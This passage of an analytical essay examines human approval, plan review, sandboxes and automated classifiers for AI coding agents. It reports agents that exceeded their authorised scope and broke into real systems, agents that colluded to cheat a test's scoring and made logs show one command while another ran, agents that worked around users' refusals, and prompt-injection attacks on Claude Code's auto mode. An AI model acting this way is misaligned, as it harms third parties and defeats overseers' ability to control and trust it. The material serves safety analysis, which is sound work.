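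Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received. This is some evidence against the idea that people who see fewer prompts will read them more carefully. But it is only a correlation, and more trusting developers may both grant more independence and check requests less closely.

These are all self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of their 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast. When researchers have compared what people say with what they do, people have tended to be laxer than they claim, as with the pilots who shut down an engine and Yan's participants who approved overreach they had earlier ruled out. If close to half of Anthropic's testers had read every prompt carefully, and careful reading were enough to recognise the planted command, far more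 than 13.6% should have refused it. Either fewer people read carefully than say so, or reading a command often isn't enough to understand it, and the surveys don't show which.

People's stated limits also conflict with common settings. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A rule that allows any Python program gives the agent access to any sensitive data in files the program can open. The survey and Anthropic's records cover different people, but such rules are common enough that some users who object to this access have probably allowed it.

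### Oversight before, during and after the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers exercised control at four points: writing standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, working out a plan with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They talked most about the final review and rarely watched the agent run, perhaps because they had cut their projects into small, quick tasks. More of the developers surveyed in 2026 described stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent.

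One developer's experience gives some direct support to the critics of late checks. Correcting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. As the critics would expect, the remedy was to change how the task was framed. But the developer found the fault in the framing by seeing what the agent did.

Others trusted the plan so much that they judged the agent's work by how good the plan looked. One said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves time, but it is safe only if the agent follows the plan and meets no surprises, such as the rules that agents found partway through their work in *Unfinished-Bench*.

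Permissions granted in advance have a similar gap. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another gave an agent full permission, and it created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project. Both agents stayed within their permissions but did more than their users had asked. With a prompt for each edit, the first user could at least have seen the name of the wrong project, but both users had given up such prompts to save time.

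Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal either. A third interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask before acting, turned down several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to, for example when the agent finds a way to finish without a sensitive file. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should let people choose between refusing one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password.

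## Incidents in which approval was absent, ignored or given

Published accounts of a few incidents follow a decision through to its consequences, which surveys and usage records seldom do. These accounts let us ask whether an approval prompt before the decisive action would have prevented the harm. Any answer is counterfactual, because the events happened once and without that prompt. The answer is slightly better supported for some of the incidents involving Claude, because Anthropic replayed parts of the agents' work with altered evidence.

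### An attacker who approved the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. In a statement quoted on Hacker News, Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which attacked roughly thirty targets and succeeded in a small number of cases.

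The attackers presented the work to the agent as legitimate security testing and divided it into small tasks. The only people who approved its actions were the attackers themselves, and they did so at only a few points. An approval prompt before every command would probably not have protected the targets, because someone who wants a break-in will approve the steps that lead to it. More prompts might have slowed the attackers down and given others more time to notice.

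Only the model, Anthropic or the targets could have stopped the campaign. Agents seldom refuse a harmful task that is split into smaller parts, but Anthropic's threat intelligence team eventually identified and disrupted the campaign.

An earlier check would have helped only if the reviewer had asked the owners of the target systems whether they had agreed to the testing. The attackers' request falsely described it as authorised, so reading the request alone would not have revealed the lie.

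Outsiders know little more than what Anthropic chose to publish. The security researcher's site mbgsec (2025) criticized the company for sharing no hard technical data that would let others investigate.

### Agents that took the internet for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the agent could look. But the agents could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment,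 and neither company knew they had access.

Nobody approved individual actions. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, with no human messages between actions, and nobody monitored the logs in real time. Anthropic later tested whether auto mode's action classifier would have intervened in three of the incidents.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
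| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records | 55% |
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | Broke into one company's system, then stopped | 7% |
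| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's data | Not tested |

If an Anthropic employee had been asked to approve each action, they would have shared the false belief that the test was sealed off. Attacking machines was the point of the exercise, so they would have had a good reason to say yes.

Results from two of Anthropic's automated checks suggest that reviewers can fail to object when they share an agent's belief about its situation. Auto mode would have blocked very little of the research model's work, and Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier is instructed to permit. A different monitor, which reviews runs afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed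 the reasoning. In that reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings simulated. A person who read the agent's explanation beside each command might be persuaded in the same way.

But a reviewer could hold the same false belief and still know more than the agent. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and Irregular's staff would have known whether they had built one. The model spent much of its run trying to open email accounts and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. If the program had asked someone from Irregular to approve a payment, that person would probably have wondered what a payment company was doing in the exercise. This assumes that the reviewer was still reading, in a run of almost 1,900 actions.

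A reviewer who knew that the agent had reached a live machine on the public internet could have done much more. When Anthropic replayed the run with one added line stating this plainly, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Less direct signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but didn't significantly change its actions.

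The timing of reminders also mattered. In another set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the harmful action. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic thinks the agents would probably not have gone onto the internet if the original prompt had stated the scope clearly. Critics of approval recommend this kind of early correction. The replays suggest that such a statement could become less effective during a long run, and that a refusal with a comment just before the action would work better.

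However, a reviewer who relied on the agent's own answers would have done better to ask earlier. At many points in the record of the run, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published it, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. Anthropic found that the wording of such questions changed the answers, so the decline is more informative than the exact percentages.

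Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, yet when asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In replays with a note from the operator prohibiting access, the model left the real company alone. A reviewer could probably have ended the attack by asking the more specific question, but might have been reassured after asking only whether the model had authorisation.

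An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. An approval prompt would have put the agent in contact with a person, who would only have had to agree that it should stop.

An agent's intent is also hard to read from its logs. In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures by agents that believed they were in a simulation. By September it regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of those results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic now attributes the incidents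 to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. If the company needed weeks and the complete record to reach this view, a person at an approval prompt could hardly have reached it in a minute. But that person could have blocked the agent from publishing a harmful package without first working out what the agent believed.

The false statement about internet access cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

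The replays have weaknesses. Language models graded most of the results and simulated the responses of outside systems, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Too many agents to approve one at a time

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a security test called ExploitGym. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was told to attack a particular program through one specified flaw, and that any other method would fail. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way.

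OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

These agents knew what they were allowed to do. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A reviewer who checked the instructions beforehand would have found the right limit stated explicitly. The flaw in the setup was that many of the tasks were impossible, which the developers had not intended.

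People did approve the work as a whole. After heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some of its tests to investigate. It approved a restart on 7 July, before any of the agents in the attack had started, but this did not prevent the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert on 27 June did not stop the testing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack once it began.

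Approving each action would have been impractical. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events, so many that the company used AI agents to analyse them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 reconstructed actions for 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. At the median speeds of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, one reviewer would have needed 34 hours to review that day's actions with the shortest prompts and 70 hours with the most effective ones.

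Nine people working eight-hour shifts could have covered the 70 hours. But nobody knew which agents would join the attack, so reviewers would have had to follow all the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

A prompt reserved for unusual actions is more realistic. On the morning of 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face and shared them with the others. Most of the attack took place the next day. If the program had paused any agent that tried to use a third party's login details, a reviewer could have refused on 10 July, knowing only that the task had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The refusal would have had to apply to every agent at once, since any of the others could have tried the same thing minutes later.

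The reviewer would also have needed an accurate prompt. The agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found such tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and every example was a small test. If the agents had used the technique more widely, a reviewer might have approved a harmless command while the program carried out something else.

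One episode suggests that some of these agents would have respected a refusal. An agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the other agents for their consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied, but only on that point. METR thinks both agents probably took part in the attack. No agent tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it. One of them reasoned that there was no user to notify, though a working approval channel would at least have given it a person to contact.

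OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. According to CyberScoop, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem remains unresolved. At the average pace of 11 July, the agents would have taken about 160 actions against Hugging Face in 30 minutes. OpenAI also tested its automated reviewer on runs from the incident and reported that it would have flagged them. It found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. That supports the critics' emphasis on framing, although the software changed as well as the wording. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so the evidence on what would have stopped these agents comes from OpenAI.

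### An instruction to ask first

Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Yan gives only a brief, second-hand account and doesn't explain why the agent disregarded either instruction.

The researcher's request was part of the task framing, which the surrounding program does not enforce. The model could lose track of the request, as in some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, or disregard it, as Mythos 5 often did with a reminder it had read three turns earlier. A typed order to stop can fail in the same ways unless the program itself halts the agent.

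An enforced prompt before the first deletion would very probably have helped. Of the counterfactuals, this one most favours per-action approval, because the researcher already knew what she wanted to be asked about and was paying enough attention to object. She would not have needed to know the agent's goal to refuse. Prompts could still have protected her less if the program had asked about hundreds of messages one by one, or if she had approved a batch without seeing its contents.

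A program can enforce a limit like hers only if it can recognise which actions the limit covers. Yan built one that sits between an agent and its tools and can forward a call, ask the user about it or block it. A language model first sorts the tools by what they can do, such as deleting or sending. On 100 tools the model had not seen before, many of them chosen to be difficult, its label for the main kind of action matched human judges' labels 90% of the time. The program asked the user when the model's confidence was low, but if the model labelled a deletion tool as harmless with high confidence, the user might never see the prompt.

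### Three actions stopped in time

Anthropic has published three cases from its own offices in which a check just before the action worked. The action classifier made these checks, so the cases are evidence about the timing of a check, not about human reviewers.

One agent had to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A person approving the plan beforehand would have seen nothing wrong, because the agent turned to the public site only after the upload failed.

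A second agent, well into a long session, tried to shut down processes on about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

In the third case, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the permissions without having to determine whether the agent had misunderstood the role or picked the broadest one for convenience.

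After each block, the agent found a safer route or consulted the user. It is again unknown whether a person would have refused the same actions. The employee who asked for read-only access would have been likely to refuse if the prompt had said "full administrative control", but unlikely to if it had shown only the role's technical name. The person with the failed upload might have approved the public site simply because the agent offered it as a solution.

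Anthropic chose these examples for the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement omits how many harmful actions the classifier missed in the same period and how many harmless ones it blocked. Anthropic also cites the fact that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a blocked action as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". But the blocked actions were not necessarily dangerous.

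### Refusals that nobody reports

A single incident can show that a failure is possible and how it can happen, but not how often it happens. In the deleted email incident, an agent ignored an instruction to ask first. In the Hugging Face attack, people approved a large experiment without learning what its agents were doing.

The Claude incidents come closest to providing a rate, because Anthropic searched for them systematically. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted every run in which the agent could have obtained internet access and hasn't said how many agents discovered that they had it, so this rate is not the chance that an agent with internet access will attack someone. The search also missed some runs, including the one behind the fourth incident. Another search, of roughly 481 million transcripts,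 found no other cases of similar severity, but most of those transcripts were unrelated to security tests.

There isn't even a figure of this kind for approval by people. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them, so some failures probably never become known. Successful refusals are even less likely to come to light. Anthropic's three blocked actions became public because they helped explain a product change, while an equally good refusal by a user is normally recorded only in a log.

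## Tests of plan review, advance limits and automated checks

If per-action approval comes too late, earlier checks should prevent more harm. A person can review an agent's plan before work starts, or limit in advance what the agent can access. Experiments on both approaches have had mixed results. The automatic review that has replaced many of Claude Code's approval prompts happens no earlier than the prompts did.

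### Flawed plans that people trusted

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5, wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out one step at a time. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

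All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans judged them exactly as the model wrote them, and could hardly tell flawed plans from good ones. Depending on the task and the group, between 79% and 97% of these participants trusted a flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted a good one.

Some of the flaws were hard to see. In a currency task, the model put two transactions into one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it dropped the second. Someone who didn't have that rule in mind would have thought the plan was sensible.

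The share of tasks that ended correctly shows what each kind of involvement achieved:

| Task | No involvement | Edited the plan | Reviewed each action | Did both |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

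Editing the plan fixed a few of the currency exchanges but introduced errors into some of the alarm tasks, where the original plan had been right. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but when carrying it out the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and only people who reviewed the actions had a chance to correct it. Across all six tasks, no arrangement was reliably better than the others.

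Newer models write better plans, but a more recent experiment also found little effect on results. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with and without a plan mode. The planning agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked clarifying questions and then presented an editable plan. People preferred plan mode and made fewer corrections afterwards, but their finished workbooks were not notably different. Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and built the prototype for Excel, attribute the benefits mainly to features such as the clarifying questions.

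They limited plans to seven steps of one sentence each and left out technical detail to make the plans easy to read. A plan that short gets more attention than a long one would, but it has no room for details such as the names of the files that a step will overwrite.

Neither experiment included a plan with a harmful purpose, so the experiments don't show whether Claude Code users, who reject 39% of its plans, would reject a harmful one.

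### How a good plan leads to a bad step

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, and usually nothing forces the agent to do so. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each run's compliance as

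C = (P × O × F)^(1/3)

where P is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, O is the share it carried out in the planned order, and F starts at 1 and falls as the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has skipped two of the four phases. P and O are then 0.5, F is 1, and C is about 0.63.

Three of the four models tended to skip the test that reproduces the bug. The fourth, Devstral-small, wrote this test so habitually that it often did so before patching, even when instructed to patch first. On a harder set of problems, compliance fell by 13% on average. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs. Similarly, a recent reminder worked better than an old one in Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5.

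These plans were general instructions that no user had approved, and the models were small or fairly old. Some departures were sensible. On easy bugs, GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug, but it followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The study shows that agents can depart from a written plan, but not that they often do so in harmful ways.

An agent can also follow a plan exactly and still do damage. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project to a staging directory by running a supplied tool. A plan for this task would list only that step, and the user would have no reason to reject it. But the tool also overwrites one of the project's source files, replacing the code with a comment. The harmful step is inside a compiled program that neither the request nor the plan describes.

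Plans also go out of date. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can call its planner again after a surprise, such as a failed test that reveals a deeper problem. The planner then revises the plan the user approved. The program could ask for approval again, but if surprises were frequent, the user would get almost as many requests as with per-action approval.

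*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes a middle course, based on users' accounts of agents that departed from plans or exceeded their authority. The user would set out a "mandate", meaning expectations for how the agent should do the task, and would step in when its terms changed. This could work for a change that the agent or the program recognises, but in the deployment case the agent did not know that it was about to exceed any limit.

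### A check partway through

A person can also review the work at a few points between the plan and the final result. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing these points to minimise total task time, including the time spent finding mistakes and redoing work.

Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake in step 2 that spoils everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the user also checks after step 5, the agent redoes only four, which takes 80 seconds. But if the mistake is in step 9, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the extra check only adds time.

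In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks during the task cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them to a single check at the end. The reduction was about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks added 4.5% to the time. Each check was also quicker, because people had only the most recent steps to review.

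This supports earlier checking over showing users nothing until the work is finished. It doesn't show whether earlier checking is better than per-action approval, which the experiment didn't include. The agents were also designed to be unreliable, with an 87.5% to 93% chance of getting each step right, so only about a third of complete runs would be free of mistakes. For a more reliable agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks.

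The only loss it involves is time, so it is a poor guide to actions that nobody can redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The type of action would then determine where the checks go, and they would look much like approval prompts.

### Limits that ignore intent

Unlike a review, a sandbox or a restricted password does not require anyone to judge what the agent is doing. Suppose an agent repairing a login page can write only inside the project folder, has no network access, and has a password that lets it read a test database but not change it. If the agent tries to delete the company's customer database, the attempt fails, whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own.

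Such limits also fall on both sides of the dispute over early and late checks. A person sets them before the task, when there is time to think, and the computer enforces them at the moment of action, when the exact command is known.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with an enforced gate for four coding agents. In one run, an agent using a DeepSeek model tried to purge a calendar through a server's administration page. The gate blocked the agent seven times, whatever credential it presented, including an administrator's token it had found in a backup file. A limit based only on passwords might have accepted that token.

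Agents rarely made such attempts. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The paper's analysis code returned "no verdict" on every comparison, so the case is better evidence of how a gate works than of how much harm it prevents.

Advance limits don't prevent harm from actions they allow. An agent with access to a project folder can still ruin the project, and one that may send email can send the wrong attachment. Limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

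Tailoring the limits to each task could reduce this drawback, if a program could predict which permissions the task will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that read a task and choose its permissions. One model, based on RoBERTa-large, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but left more risk by granting permissions that tasks didn't need.

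People who set limits in advance can also allow too much. In Yan's experiment, they stopped less overreach than people who approved every action. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. A sandbox without that access would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent intended.

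### How Claude Code reviews an action

Automatic review is an attempt to keep a check on each action without using up a person's attention. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode works like this:

1. A probe scans whatever the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning before the material reaches the agent.
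2. Some actions skip review. These include reads, searches, actions that a narrow user rule allows, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. The program sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
3. All other actions go to the action classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. In its first stage, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
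4. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the decision. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in. If the session has no way to ask a user, the program ends it.

The classifier checks each action against more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as mass deletions of cloud storage and attempts to turn off logging. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as permission.

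When an agent delegates work to a second agent, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does appears authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the first agent hands them over.

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from using them to persuade the classifier. Planted instructions usually enter through results, so leaving those out makes the classifier harder to hijack. But with these omissions, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

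In other Anthropic tests, the classifier performed worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's text and the results. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Every version decided just before the action ran, so the differences came only from the information it received.

An approval prompt appears at that moment too. As in Cong and colleagues' test, the advantage over judging a command alone comes from the added information, here the original request, rather than from acting earlier. A user at a prompt has the same advantage if they still remember the request at step forty.

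### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from staff) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the blocked actions can be harmless. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones.

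The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also included only actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might force-push, overwriting the earlier history of those changes. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved something similar before. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

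The classifier's error here concerns the user's intent, not the agent's. An attentive user would be less likely to make it, because the person who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether that included rewriting its history. Anthropic itself wrote in March that someone who carefully approves every action might be worse off with the classifier.

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. According to Anthropic, the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

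That figure combines attacks that Anthropic had studied with others that Apollo had withheld. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of the withheld attacks, the new one would miss about 8%. So the improvement seems to extend to new attacks, although Anthropic doesn't say whether false alarms rose. The attacks were more malicious than what agents do unprompted, so neither this rate nor the 89% of planted commands that the classifier blocked measures how often it would succeed in ordinary work.

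### Tests by outsiders

In April 2026, a test built around vague requests produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four kinds of work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting leftover files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts, which together with the paper's percentages imply this breakdown:

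| | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 27 of 91 | 22 of 69 |
| File edits that skipped review | 0 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Total | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Overall, 81% of the dangerous actions got through. Many never reached the classifier because edits inside the project skip review. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the files that recorded the job's state instead. A human reviewer would also have missed these edits in a mode that allows file edits without asking.

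The first row is more troubling, because the classifier blocked 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so it couldn't distinguish them in this test. Ji and colleagues deliberately left out the details that would have shown what the user allowed, and a language model applied the labels with some human checking. The 81% therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions. But it is what one would expect from a classifier whose main weakness is judging consent, and it suggests that asking the user would often be better than blocking or approving the action.

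The classifier can also give too much weight to what the user types. *Ajar* (2026) tested which tool calls auto mode would stop. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, but allowed every call presented to it when the same instruction was in the user's message. This makes sense if the user means what they typed, but it offers little protection against a malicious user or one who pastes in text without reading it. Since August, Anthropic has described a category of "hard denies", which the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them. Sending secrets outside the company is one example.

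In the deployment case from *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. In a second case, it allowed a database update that also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the reviewer a short report of what changed. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough for the reviewer to block the command without reading the program. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part it needed. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. Commands that depend on outside services are harder to test this way. For example, testing a command that sends an email safely requires a fake mail server.

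Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer checked its actions, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

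Simon Willison describes an attack in which a routine-looking command downloads a malicious package. Better judgement may not stop this attack, because the harmful code isn't on the machine until the command runs. In August, Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent it and resolved to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

An attack published later that month gave some support to this caution. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Johann Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The samples were tiny, with three successes in five runs for the main version. His results are compatible with Trajectory Labs', because a fixed set of scenarios can't include every possible attack. The reply to Rehberger, which Crosley endorses, was that the real security boundary is operating-system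 isolation combined with control over outgoing network traffic. On that view, automatic review should run inside a sandbox and can't replace one.

### OpenAI's reviewer and the missing category

OpenAI's equivalent, a Codex mode called "Approve for me", already works this way, because its reviewer handles only actions that need to go beyond the sandbox. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes two differences from Claude Code. Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's own messages, which the agent can use to argue for its actions. The reviewer can also open files, so it can read the test script before approving `npm test`, while Claude Code's classifier cannot look further into a script before deciding. Nobody has compared the two sets of information using the same underlying model, so it isn't clear which is better.

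Automatic review is still optional in Codex, but Claude Code now starts in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn auto mode on, which prevents a downloaded project from setting its own level of supervision. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

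This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that none of 21 deployed systems used "intent anchoring", in which a program validates all of an agent's later actions against the user's original request. Their survey ran to April 2026, a month after Anthropic described auto mode. The strict definition partly explains the difference. Auto mode doesn't compare every action with the request, because reads and project edits skip the classifier, and it applies fixed rules as well as the user's wishes. It was also optional at the time, and could have been counted as a form of runtime approval under the survey's categories.

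Under a looser definition, the count is above zero. Two of the best-known coding agents now use a model to check whether the user authorised an action. Both models compare the action with the user's intent, without having to establish the agent's intent.
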